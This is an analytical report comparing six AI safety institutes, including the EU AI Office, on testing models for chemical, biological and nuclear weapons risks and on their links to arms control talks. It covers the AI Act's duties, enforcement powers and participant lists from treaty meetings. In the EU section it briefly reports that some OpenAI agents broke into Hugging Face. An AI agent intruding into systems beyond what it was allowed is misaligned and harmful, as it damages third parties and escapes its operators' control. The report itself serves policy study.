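According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit. Most of the 40 have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the unit in July. By either count, the unit is a little bigger than the whole Japanese or Korean institute and far smaller than the UK's.

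Some of these people are well known in the field. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* names Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, as the unit's first staff member. The office has also been looking for people who know about weapons, and the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call from July, lists CBRN among the risk areas in which the office wants specialists.

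The call is for about 40 contract agents in 2027, most of them for the two enforcement units. They would start on one-year contracts and could stay for up to six years. The eligibility conditions don't include a security clearance, although the Commission could ask for one later.

All of this depends on the 2027 budget. When the European Parliament and the member states amended the AI Act in July 2026, they promised the office "adequate resources", but made this subject to the normal budget procedure. In the preamble they asked for enough permanent staff, which one-year contracts do not provide. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement.

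### A regulator among voluntary partners

The office also represents the EU in the International Network, where most of the other members depend on companies' goodwill. The Commission tasks the office with working with "similar institutions worldwide" and supporting international agreements on AI, and an adviser for international affairs helps with this. In October 2026 Virkkunen called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations.

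The two roles can conflict. A company may be more open with the UK institute, which can't punish it, than with the AI Office, which could use the same test result as evidence for a fine. The AI Act also requires the office to protect companies' confidential information, so it can share test methods with the rest of the Network more easily than a company's unpublished CBRN results.

Being a regulator also has an advantage. Unlike Korea's institute or Singapore's government, the office doesn't have to wait for a company to offer it access to a model.

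### How weapons risk becomes a legal duty

The AI Act treats a model and the product built on it separately. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and a chatbot that runs on it is an "AI system". The duties that matter most for weapons apply to the models, and they build on one another:

1. A developer finds out whether its model poses "systemic risk". The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes this for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations (a one followed by 25 zeros). The Commission can also designate other models.
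2. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will.
3. Under Article 55, it evaluates the model, including by red teaming, and then assesses and reduces the systemic risks.
4. It protects the model against theft and reports serious incidents to the office.

None of these articles mentions chemical or biological weapons. The Act defines systemic risk broadly, as the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety and society. CBRN risks appear only in the preamble, where Recital 110 mentions models that lower the barriers to developing or using weapons. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own.

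The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, spells out the duty. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, with input from companies and others. Its safety and security chapter lists four systemic risks that developers must always assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The CBRN category covers accidents as well as attacks, and applies to any model that makes a weapon much easier to obtain or much more harmful.

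A developer that follows the Code first writes a general framework that sets risk tiers for its models, defined mostly by what a model can do. For each new model, the developer then works out scenarios in which someone could misuse it, tests it, and compares the results with the tiers. A biological scenario might specify the attacker's skill and the stage at which the model helps. In most cases the developer must also bring in independent evaluators. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back.

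When the developer releases the model, it sends the office a report explaining the risks, the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead. Any public version can be shorter and omit sensitive details, so the office should know much more about a company's CBRN tests than outsiders do.

The Code lets each developer set its own risk tiers, so two companies could draw opposite conclusions from the same score on a biology test. The office can dispute a developer's reasoning, but to do so it needs its own view of how much help with a weapon is too much.

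Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A company that doesn't sign must still obey Article 55 and show in some other way that it does.

### What the office may demand

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the office had to wait a year to enforce them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement began on 2 August 2026 and lists CBRN incidents first among the large-scale harms that developers of the most advanced models must address. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

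*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) matches the office's main powers to four articles of the Act. The table adds an example of how the office could use each power in a weapons case.

| Article | Power | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Obtain the full results of a company's biology tests |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and get access to it | Put the office's own CBRN questions to the model |
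| 93 | Order corrective measures | Demand stronger safeguards or a recall |
| 101 | Impose fines | Punish a company that skipped the assessment |

The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Access under Article 92 can include a model's source code, and the office can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model.

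The office can evaluate a model only if the documents are insufficient to judge compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk, and it must consult the AI Board first. The 60 independent experts on the Act's Scientific Panel can prompt an investigation with a formal alert. The Act doesn't require developers to get the office's approval before releasing a model.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, on 24 August the office sent developers its first formal requests for information and asked those whose models pose systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. Article 55 includes the duty to assess CBRN risks, so the office has at least begun to check the part of the law relevant to weapons risks.

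In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Regnier was answering a question about OpenAI's agents rather than weapons. Some of those agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. A recall would have little effect on a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

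### What the 2026 amendments changed

The amendments of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the core of these rules unchanged. They entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before enforcement began. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not amend Articles 51 to 55, which set out the duties for models, or Articles 88 to 94 and 101, which cover enforcement and fines.

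It does change the rules on codes of practice. The original Act let the Commission approve a code and make it generally valid across the EU. The new version of Article 56(6) drops that option and has the Commission assess whether the codes are adequate and publish the result. Companies that refuse to sign the Code therefore have less reason to fear that the Commission will impose it on them.

The biggest additions concern AI systems. The office is now the only supervisor for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this among the main changes for businesses. In these cases the office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the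 company's average daily income or turnover. These powers have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The office's inspection powers help with weapons risks only indirectly. They usually cover a company's own chatbot, but the duty to assess CBRN risks under Article 55 applies to the underlying model. Articles 91 to 93, which cover models, don't provide for inspections. The office may use what it learns about a system only to enforce the AI Act. Article 55 is part of the Act, so documents from inspecting a chatbot could presumably support a case about the model. But the office can't enter premises outside the EU, and many of the leading developers do their work in the US.

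### The contract for CBRN tests

The office buys much of its CBRN expertise. It sought outside help with monitoring companies and assessing the risks of their models through a European Commission tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*. Of the tender's six lots, one is for CBRN risks, four are for other dangers such as cyberattacks and manipulation, and one is for software and computing infrastructure to test AI agents.

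The six lots are worth €9.08 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. An equal split would give the CBRN lot about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year over its three-year term. The real figure could be quite different because the amount of work varies by lot.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. It announced the award in February 2026, in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), which describes the roles of the members:

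- FAR.AI contributes AI safety research and red teaming.
- SecureBio assesses biological threats.
- SaferAI works on governance and risk modelling.
- Three subcontractors add threat modelling (GovAI), CBRN expertise (Nemesys Insights) and the engineering of evaluations (Equistamp).

The group will hold workshops with the office to identify how people could use AI to cause harm with CBRN materials, and to set thresholds for when a risk becomes serious. Those thresholds could give the office the independent standard it needs to recognize when a company has set its own tiers too leniently.

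The contractors then have to turn the scenarios into tests. Some will be new and visible only to the Commission, so developers can't train their models on the questions. Others are existing public tests, which the contractors will fit into the same framework. The office can also order more complex work, including red teaming and uplift studies, and it gets regular briefings on new models, incidents and ways around safeguards.

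The contract covers both preparing and carrying out assessments of frontier models. On paper, this is a broader programme than any the other five institutes have publicly described. Its value will depend on the quality of the tests, and €1.5 million would not pay for many large uplift studies with human participants.

The announcements by FAR.AI and SecureBio (2026) were made at the start of the contract, so they contain no results. Even successful tests may produce little public information, as in France, but the office could still publish how many models it has tested and what it asked companies to change.

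The US institute had already awarded SecureBio a contract for similar evaluations. Shared suppliers could make American and European results easier to compare. They could also lead the US and the EU to overlook the same risks, since so few groups outside government do this work.

### Who else deals with these weapons

The EU divides responsibility for CBRN threats among many bodies, and DG CNECT is not one of the traditional ones.

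| Body | Part in dealing with CBRN threats | What it could add to the office's work |
|---|---|---|
| European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service | Coordinates foreign policy on arms control and the spread of weapons | Knowledge of treaties and of states' weapons programmes |
| DG HOME, the home affairs department | Works on counter-terrorism and controls on dangerous materials | Realistic scenarios for attacks by individuals or small groups |
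| HERA, the health emergency authority | Prepares medicines and equipment for health emergencies | A view of which biological and chemical threats would be hardest to treat |
| Member states | Run the intelligence services, armed forces and most police work | Secret information about actual threats |

HERA and DG HOME are part of the Commission, so their officials are colleagues of the AI Office's staff. The External Action Service is a separate institution but works closely with the Commission. Another Commission service pays for CBRN projects abroad. One of them, TED's *Strengthening crime scene forensics and prosecution capabilities in investigating CBRN incidents*, concerns police and court work in the Middle East.

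The EU is better organised to help the office with cybersecurity than with weapons. It has a specialised cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which supports DG CNECT, and Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos. There is no single equivalent agency that the office could ask about weapons, which helps to explain why it hired a consortium.

Under the EU's founding treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. As in Korea, a commercial chatbot is covered even if a terrorist uses it. But the office can't use the Act to make a national intelligence service reveal what it knows about that terrorist, or to obtain the results that INESIA produces for the French state.

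### What the office can see

This division lets the office learn a lot about companies but little about attackers. It can find out what information a model can provide about toxins, how well the safeguards work and whether the developer ignored a warning from its own staff. It has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, which could matter a lot if a company hides a bad test result. National agencies are more likely to know whether anyone is trying to use a model for an attack, what equipment they have and which steps they can't complete.

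Intelligence about attackers and test results from models are each of limited use without the other. Testers who don't know what real attackers struggle with may write questions about the wrong steps. An intelligence service that has never tested the model may not realise that it can now solve a problem that used to stop amateurs. The contractors' workshops could combine the two kinds of information if national experts with the right clearances took part, but the published plans mention only the AI Office and the consortium.

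The duty to report serious incidents doesn't fill the gap either. The Act defines these incidents mainly by the harm they cause, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. If a model gave someone useful instructions for a nerve agent and the police arrested that person before they caused any harm, the developer might not have to report it as a serious incident.

The office can also be slow to hear of events that companies would rather handle themselves. The EU learned about the Hugging Face break-in from "a corporate blog post", according to Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act and is quoted by 高. The office got its enforcement powers shortly afterwards and can now ask about such incidents, but it first has to know that they have happened.

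If the office itself discovered a dangerous model, the Act would let it demand safeguards from the company, restrict the model and eventually impose a fine. The Act has no comparable procedure for warning HERA, the diplomats or national security agencies. Officials could presumably call them, but they would have to decide how much of the company's confidential information they may reveal. In France, the SGDSN's job is to connect such officials, and the AI Office has no equivalent above it.

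### Weapons work: 3 out of 3

The EU AI Office gets a 3 because it has commissioned tests of models for CBRN risks. The evidence is better than for Korea or France in that the Commission's tender notice and the winner's announcement both describe the work in detail and cover all four kinds of weapons. It is weaker in that these documents show what the office has ordered, while the French and Korean evidence is about work researchers have reportedly done. A stricter scale that counted only completed tests would give the office a 2 if the contractors have only held workshops and written questions so far.

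The office's legal powers don't affect the rating, because an institute can run excellent tests without any power over companies, as the UK's has done, and a regulator with the right to demand a model might never test it on chemistry. Without the contract, the office would get a 1 for naming CBRN among the risks it polices.

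## Who represents these governments in weapons talks, and whether the institutes take part

Most of these governments' negotiators on biological weapons are diplomats, with advisers lent by defence, health and science bodies. Nobody from the six AI safety institutes appears on the participant lists for two Biological Weapons Convention meetings in 2025. An Anthropic employee registered for one of those meetings, and three AI developers were on the programme to brief diplomats the following August. So, on the public record, diplomats have heard about AI models from the companies that build them but not from these institutes.

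### The treaties and their talks about AI

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors and only a small support unit at the UN. In 2022 its members set up a working group to strengthen it. The group decides by consensus and must report to a review conference in 2027. One of its seven topics is developments in science and technology, which include AI.

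In August 2026 the group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, opened a session by pointing to reports that AI had helped design viruses never seen in nature. He warned that "a gap may emerge" between such capabilities and governments' ability to prevent their misuse, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by Richard Guthrie.

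Delegates spent most of that week on the wording of the group's final report. The draft's main response to new technology would be a permanent mechanism for scientific advice. Experts would serve as individuals, and a review group would report to the members every year. Temporary groups could also study a topic for a limited time, and AI would be an obvious choice.

By the end of August, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on about 93.5% of the text, but none of it binds them unless they agree on the whole text. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions. Italy's departing ambassador warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding". The group scheduled its final session for 7 to 11 December 2026.

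The US is more interested in using AI to enforce the ban. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would use AI to help uphold it, according to NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that the US also encouraged other countries in 2025 to join an American-led initiative on AI verification. If an AI system ever helps to judge whether a state is violating the ban, someone will have to measure how often the system is wrong, and AI safety institutes are among the few public bodies with practice in that kind of test.

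The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has much stronger institutions than the biological weapons treaty. Its organisation in The Hague, the OPCW, employs inspectors and has a Scientific Advisory Board. The board's temporary working group on AI met for the third time in September 2025, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025). Negotiators on biological weapons are still trying to make this kind of expert group possible.

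The third treaty is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members normally hold a review conference every five years. Nuclear diplomats who discuss AI tend to worry about its use in the systems that command nuclear weapons. An institute that tests commercial chatbots has little to contribute on that subject. Its work is more relevant to nuclear security, the protection of materials and facilities from thieves and saboteurs. Governments cooperate on nuclear security largely through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna.

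### How governments put a delegation together

An ambassador or another diplomat already posted to Geneva usually leads a government's delegation to a meeting on biological weapons. Arms control officials from the foreign ministry travel from the capital to join the delegation. Many governments also send people who know about diseases, laboratories or defence.

The UK brought 14 people to the working group's session in August 2025, including three from its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Sweden brought two scientists from its defence research agency, and Switzerland brought two arms control specialists from the Spiez Laboratory, which works on protection against CBRN weapons. The US delegation included a science adviser from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The same laboratory also took part in a technical exchange on AI, the Livermore workshop with Korea's institute, which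 began three days after the treaty session in Geneva ended. There is no sign that the same person went to both.

Foreign ministries don't always lead the delegations. A senior official for science and research headed Kenya's in December 2025, and a brigadier general from the defence ministry headed Zimbabwe's in August. Advisers don't have to be civil servants. Korea took a university professor and someone from a biotechnology industry association to both meetings. A delegation could easily include a researcher from an AI safety institute if the foreign ministry asked for one.

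Small delegations have less room for specialists. Guthrie notes that several have only one person available most of the time, and Singapore registered one diplomat for the two-week session in August 2025.

### What the participant lists show

The search for institute staff uses two lists. The UN's *List of participants* (2025) covers the working group's session of 11 to 22 August 2025. The *Provisional list of participants* (2025), from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), covers the annual meeting of the convention's members that December. The table shows whom the six governments registered, including interns and trainees.

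| Government | August 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 7, all from the foreign ministry or its disarmament delegation in Geneva | The same 7 |
| South Korea | 7, among them mission staff, a professor and a researcher from a trade security agency | 13, among them four disease control officials and a weapons verification officer |
| Canada | 4, all from the foreign ministry or the Geneva mission | 3, from the same two places |
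| Singapore | 1 diplomat | 3 diplomats and 2 defence ministry officials |
| France | 10, mostly diplomats, with one official from the SGDSN | 12, including the same SGDSN official |
| EU | 7, mostly from the diplomatic service, with an outside adviser | 9, including the same adviser |

Neither list includes anyone from J-AISI, Korea AISI, the Canadian or Singaporean institutes, INESIA's four member organisations or the EU AI Office. Korea's science ministry, Canada's innovation department and Singapore's digital ministry are also absent. The UK and US institutes don't appear either, although both have done far more work on weapons risks than most of the six.

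The French official from the SGDSN is the closest match. The SGDSN helps steer INESIA, so the same organisation is involved in testing AI models and has an official in the weapons talks. The list doesn't give this official's field, and the SGDSN is large enough that the official may never have dealt with INESIA.

Singapore's two defence officials work on international security and emerging technologies, which presumably include AI. Singapore's government evidently sees a connection between new technology and biological weapons, but it drew on the defence ministry for the expertise.

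People who work in AI came with non-governmental organisations instead. In December, INHR's delegation included Anthropic's head of global affairs and the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety (listed as the "Foundation Model Forum"). In August, NTI's delegation included the founder of Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety. A scientist from ARIA, a British government research funder, was in a non-governmental delegation at both meetings. Institute staff could presumably have done the same.

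This is only weak evidence that the institutes have no part in weapons diplomacy. The search did not cover the working group's sessions of December 2025, February 2026 and August 2026, any OPCW meetings, or the nuclear review process. The December list is provisional. An institute's employee on loan to a ministry might appear under the ministry's name, and some governments, such as Saudi Arabia's, list most of their people only as "member" or "delegate". Diplomats can also get advice at home from people who never travel to Geneva.

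Sending a specialist to the December meeting would have achieved little anyway. Members had planned for three days, but after Russia made procedural objections, the meeting closed the day it opened, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025).

### Working papers

An institute's findings could also reach the negotiators through the working papers that governments submit to these meetings. UNODA's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists 44 for the December meeting. France, Japan and Singapore each submitted one, and the EU's member states submitted one together. Canada and Korea joined a paper that Ireland submitted for 50 countries. No AI safety institute appears among the submitters, but the entries give only the countries' names, so the list would not show whether a paper drew on an institute's test results.

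CBW Events' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group*, an incomplete catalogue, lists six working papers for the August 2025 session. Russia wrote three, Chile two and Australia one. Their titles cover subjects such as verification, biosecurity and regional health projects, and none mentions AI or an institute.

### Side events and workshops

Much of the contact between AI specialists and arms control specialists happens outside the formal talks. Governments, UN bodies and non-profits hold side events before the day's session or over lunch, and they can invite anyone they like.

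The August 2026 programme published by UNODA listed a 45-minute briefing on frontier AI and biological risk, with speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and a biosecurity expert from Johns Hopkins University. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a non-profit, organised the briefing so that diplomats could hear directly what current systems can and can't do.

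The developers who attended know their own models better than anyone, but they also have a commercial interest in how dangerous those models sound. Someone from a public institute could have told the diplomats which of the companies' claims outside testers had checked. Staff from Korea's or France's institute might have been able to contribute, although secrecy would have limited how much they could say.

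Three days earlier, UNODA and the non-profit AI Safety Asia had planned a simulation in which diplomats would face a biological crisis involving AI. It was part of an EU-funded series on science for diplomats. The US and Germany held an event on AI tools for implementing the convention. In February, the US State Department had invited industry experts to discuss the uses of AI and its biological risks, according to UNODA's page for that session.

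Canada helped organise an event in August 2026 on disinformation about biological weapons, with a speaker from the foreign ministry. Canada's AI safety institute has a project on disinformation campaigns that would have suited the event. The programme listed academics from London and Baltimore but nobody from the institute.

The same ministry paid for a workshop in Vienna in October 2025 on the risks that AI and internet-connected devices pose to nuclear facilities. *Nuclear Security in a Changing World* (2025), published by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a think tank, describes the participants as researchers and people from the nuclear industry, international organisations and nuclear laboratories. Canada's diplomats are therefore active on AI and weapons, apparently without their country's AI safety institute.

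On 2 December 2025, the Vienna centre held a half-day meeting and a panel with the Frontier Model Forum on AI and nuclear security. The panellists came from the Forum, an Austrian research institute, INTERPOL and the IAEA. According to the centre, they discussed how AI could give less sophisticated attackers new abilities, and how much public information about the nuclear sector a model could help an attacker process. They also wanted the two fields to agree on a common vocabulary.

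Public institutes could help with that, since they already spend much of their time agreeing on terms and methods for tests. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what or who else attended. Institute staff may have been in the audience.

A workshop that RAND and NTI held in Paris on 11 February 2025, alongside the international AI summit, had AI safety institutes in its title. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) summarises the recommendations of the policymakers and technical experts who attended. They wanted measurable warning signs, each tied in advance to a response, and harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks so that testers could study misuse safely. They also wanted AI and biosecurity specialists to share information more easily while keeping it confidential.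 The summary describes the participants only in general terms, so it doesn't show which institutes attended.

UN disarmament officials have also sought out AI specialists. In September 2025, one official spoke at a robotics conference in Seoul, in a session hosted by Google DeepMind and Seoul National University. A visit to Princeton University followed in October. UNODA's *Doing Innovation Responsibly* explains that technical people in civilian AI are often unaware that misuse of their work could threaten international security, or unsure what to do about it. The EU also funds this project.

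The Seoul session took place a month after the Livermore workshop, a short drive from the offices of Korea's institute. Its speakers were two Korean professors, a DeepMind researcher and the UN official. The institute was absent, perhaps because the subject was robots rather than pathogens, but the session was still a missed chance to meet.

The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, is trying to make such contacts more regular. It convened several dialogues on how science and technology could strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention (UNIDIR, 2026). At one of its August side events, a member of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board was due to explain what the new mechanism could learn from older advisory bodies. The OPCW's group on AI might be the easiest official forum for an institute to approach, since it deals with technical questions and has no treaty text to negotiate.

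### Diplomatic ties: a second scale

These contacts need a rating of their own, separate from the one for weapons work. This scale also runs from 0 to 3 and was likewise devised for this comparison:

- 0: no ties found.
- 1: a foreign or defence ministry has a seat in the institute's governance.
- 2: the institute has done documented joint work with a foreign ministry.
- 3: the institute's staff or findings have been part of a delegation.

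| Institute | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1 | Foreign and defence ministry seats on its council and steering committee |
| South Korea | 2 | Two technical exchanges with the US State Department |
| Canada | 0 | No tie found |
| Singapore | 0 | No tie found |
| France | 1 | Joint steering by the SGDSN |
| EU | 0 | No tie found |

Korea's rating of 2 is the most misleading of these because the institute earned it by working with the US State Department. Judged only on its ties to Korea's own diplomats, it would get a 0. The exchanges still have some value because the State Department also leads the US delegation, so what the Korean researchers said could in principle have reached American negotiators before it reached Korean ones.

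Japan's 1 understates its position. The head of the Foreign Policy Bureau holds one of the foreign ministry's seats on the institute's council. Two officials from the bureau's disarmament and non-proliferation department were in Geneva for both meetings, and the head of the bureau could easily put them in touch with the institute. But the foreign ministry has sometimes sent only an economic official to discuss the institute, so the disarmament specialists may know little about it.

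France's rating is based on a slightly generous reading of the scale, since the SGDSN is not a ministry. But it does similar work to a defence ministry on these subjects, and it has far more influence over INESIA than a single council seat would give it. France would get a 3 if the SGDSN official in Geneva turned out to have used INESIA's findings on biology or chemistry.

The EU's 0 covers only the AI Office. The EU as a whole does a lot in this field, including funding two of the UN's programmes on AI and disarmament. But the diplomatic service represents the EU in Geneva, and there is no public record of the AI Office advising it on weapons. The office's CBRN contractors may eventually produce results worth passing on.

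Canada and Singapore both have diplomats active in weapons talks and active AI safety institutes, but there is no visible connection between the diplomats and the institutes. This is more surprising in Canada, because its foreign ministry has already sponsored work on AI and nuclear security. Singapore's defence ministry has officials for emerging technologies who would be natural contacts for the institute, but the government has not announced any cooperation between them.

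### Whether testers belong in a delegation

There are decent reasons to keep the institutes out of weapons talks. A delegate works under a government's instructions, so an institute that wants other countries to trust its measurements may not want its staff to serve as delegates. The members of the International Network call themselves "technical organisations", which is easier to believe if their staff don't negotiate treaties.

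Companies might object as well. Outside the EU, most institutes see unreleased models only if the developer agrees. A developer that shared a model for safety testing would not want the results used in a dispute between Russia and the US. The AI Act also limits what the EU's AI Office may do with companies' confidential information.

Secrecy is also a concern. Delegations from 119 member countries attended the December 2025 meeting, and the UN streams the working group's public sessions online. A detailed account of the information a model can provide about a pathogen would reach every government there, including any that might want a biological weapon.

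Time is also short. Korea has six people who test models, and a working group session can last two weeks. Delegates now spend much of that time on legal drafting. In August 2026, for example, they discussed whether "biannually" meant twice a year or every other year.

Defence laboratories have most of the same problems but still send people to the talks. The British and Swedish scientists in Geneva work for organisations with far more secrets than a university centre in Singapore. An adviser can sit behind the ambassador and say nothing in public. The ambassador needs to know, for example, whether the newest models can guide a beginner through a step that used to take years of training, but doesn't need the test questions or the scores. Companies that brief diplomats themselves have little reason to object if a public institute does the same.

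The worry about independence is harder to answer. The proposed advisory mechanism would help, because its experts would serve in their own capacity and declare conflicts of interest, so an institute's scientist could take part without speaking for the government. But governments would still nominate the experts, and the members may fail to create the mechanism.

Until then, most institutes probably don't need a seat in the delegation. A confidential briefing for the diplomats before each major meeting would provide most of the benefit of a seat and take the institute perhaps a day. It wouldn't reveal a company's data to foreign governments or require a tester to defend a national position. France could arrange this through the SGDSN, and Japan through the foreign ministry officials on the institute's council. In Korea, Canada, Singapore and the EU, someone would first have to decide who should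 contact whom.

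## Whether placement predicts attention to weapons risks

Placement is a poor guide to an institute's weapons work. France's institute, the only one that a security body helps to steer, scores 3. Korea's, which works for a science ministry, and the EU AI Office, which is part of a digital department, also score 3. Six cases are too few to show how much placement matters in general, but they do show that an institute can test models for weapons risks without a security body in charge.

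### Why the seat might matter

Political scientists have long argued that officials' jobs shape what they think. The best-known version is Graham Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), which treats government decisions as the result of bargaining among officials who each see a different side of a problem. Allison repeated the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit", which Don K. Price probably used first.

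One of Allison's examples is the B-36, a bomber that the US Air Force wanted and the Navy opposed. An admiral called it a bad gamble with national security. The Air Force secretary replied, in effect, that it could destroy targets that armies might need years to reach. Each view was predictable from the speaker's job. Allison thought such predictions worked well for budgets and weapons purchases, but warned that people also bring their own commitments to a job.

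Allison also described "action-channels", the regular procedures that determine who takes part in a decision and who carries it out. For an AI safety institute, the channel for reporting a dangerous finding may matter more than anyone's opinions.

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the logic of Allison's models and concluded that they needed substantial reformulation. Surveys of Norwegian civil servants offer firmer evidence. Egeberg and Trondal (2009), in *Political Leadership and Bureaucratic Autonomy*, compared officials inside ministries with officials in separate agencies. In 2006, 89% of ministry officials and 67% of agency officials considered signals from political leaders important in their work. The wishes of users and clients were important to 77% of agency officials and 67% of ministry officials.

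The gap in attention to political leaders remained when Egeberg and Trondal compared officials of similar rank, or who spent similar amounts of time drafting laws. They explain it by limited attention, since nobody can follow every problem and people concentrate on the ones their unit expects them to handle. In a related survey, *Explaining government bureaucrats' behaviour*, Egeberg and Stigen found that an official's position was by far the most important influence on behaviour. Education and earlier jobs also mattered, but political attitudes did not.

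These surveys rely on officials' own accounts of their work and cover one small country. They also concern organisational position rather than geographical location. Egeberg and Trondal (2010) found in *Agencification and Location. Does Agency Site Matter?* that an agency's geographical location made little difference to its autonomy or influence.

In *Flawed by Design*, Amy Zegart traces the origins of the CIA and two other US security bodies in the late 1940s to explain how agencies get their structure. Existing departments had the expertise and the incentive to weaken a new competitor, and they did. The CIA began without the legal authority it needed, and its analysis branch never recovered. If Zegart is right, a security ministry might prefer a weak AI safety institute to a strong one that it doesn't control.

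### Four ways placement could work

Testing the general argument requires separating four ways placement could matter: through an institute's mandate, its access to secrets, its staff and the officials they meet.

A ministry tends to write a mandate around its own job. The institutes under industry and digital officials, in Japan, Canada and Singapore, can therefore be expected to work on trust in AI products. Korea's can be expected to do general research on testing, France's to combine security with product reliability, and the EU's to follow EU law. These predictions hold fairly well for Canada, Singapore, the EU and Japan's first two years. France's institute, INESIA, matched its prediction only later. When it opened, LNE named national security as a purpose but did not list weapons among its missions.

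Placement clearly fails to predict Korea's attention to weapons risks. The law behind Korea AISI doesn't mention weapons, yet the institute lists chemical and biological weapons first among its examples of risks that need national management. A broad mandate allows weapons work but doesn't make it likely. The Japan AI Safety Institute had similar freedom, describing its scope as flexible and open to global trends, but used it mostly to write guides for companies.

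France's institute should have the best access to secret information, followed by Japan's, whose council has always included the defence ministry and the police. Canada's and Korea's institutes would have to ask other agencies for help. Singapore's university researchers would find it even harder to get such information, and the EU AI Office can't make national intelligence services share anything. But the EU has the most fully described programme of CBRN tests. Its contractors can write a demanding biology test from scientific knowledge, although secret information could improve it.

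The prediction from the staff channel is gloomier. All six institutes recruit mainly from computing and related fields, so none should have many people who can judge a recipe for a toxin. That seems to be right, and it helps explain why some of the more active institutes have turned to outsiders. Korea's learned from American weapons laboratories, and the EU hired a consortium. France hasn't disclosed who marked its models' answers. Hiring a few former weapons specialists would help, but if Egeberg and Stigen's result holds outside Norway, their new position would influence them more than their old one.

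Egeberg and Trondal report that agency officials have relatively little contact with ministries other than their own. On that basis, Japan's, Korea's and Singapore's institutes should be the most isolated, since they all sit outside a ministry. Staff at Canada's and the EU's institutes should know their own departments well but few weapons specialists. France's institute should have the best contacts because of the SGDSN's staff.

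Thomas Bertin runs an SGDSN unit whose core work is preventing the spread of CBRN weapons. He described the unit to members of parliament in June 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 73*, 2026). It analyses which countries or groups might acquire such weapons, and it coordinates both controls on exports with civilian and military uses and a system that restricts entry to sensitive laboratories. An AI model that explained the knowledge protected in those laboratories to anyone who asked would defeat much of the purpose of restricting entry, so the unit has an obvious reason to care about INESIA's results.

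It is less clear that the two work together, since being in the same organisation doesn't guarantee it. Bertin's opening statement named AI and CBRN as two of four key technologies in France's national strategic review, but didn't mention INESIA. Panthéon-Sorbonne's (2026) summary of a talk by the head of the SGDSN lists INESIA among the responses to one set of threats and covers CBRN under a separate heading. Both sources predate INESIA's presentation of its CBRN work in December, and neither speaker was describing the institute in detail.

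### The six compared

| Institute | Host body | Steering body | Weapons work (0 to 3) | Diplomatic ties (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | IPA, an agency under the industry ministry | Cabinet Office, through a council of ministries | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | ETRI, a state research institute | Science ministry | 3 | 2 |
| Canada | Innovation department | Innovation department | 0 | 0 |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | IMDA, the digital regulator | 0 | 0 |
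| France | None, since four member bodies supply the staff | SGDSN and the economy ministry | 3 | 1 |
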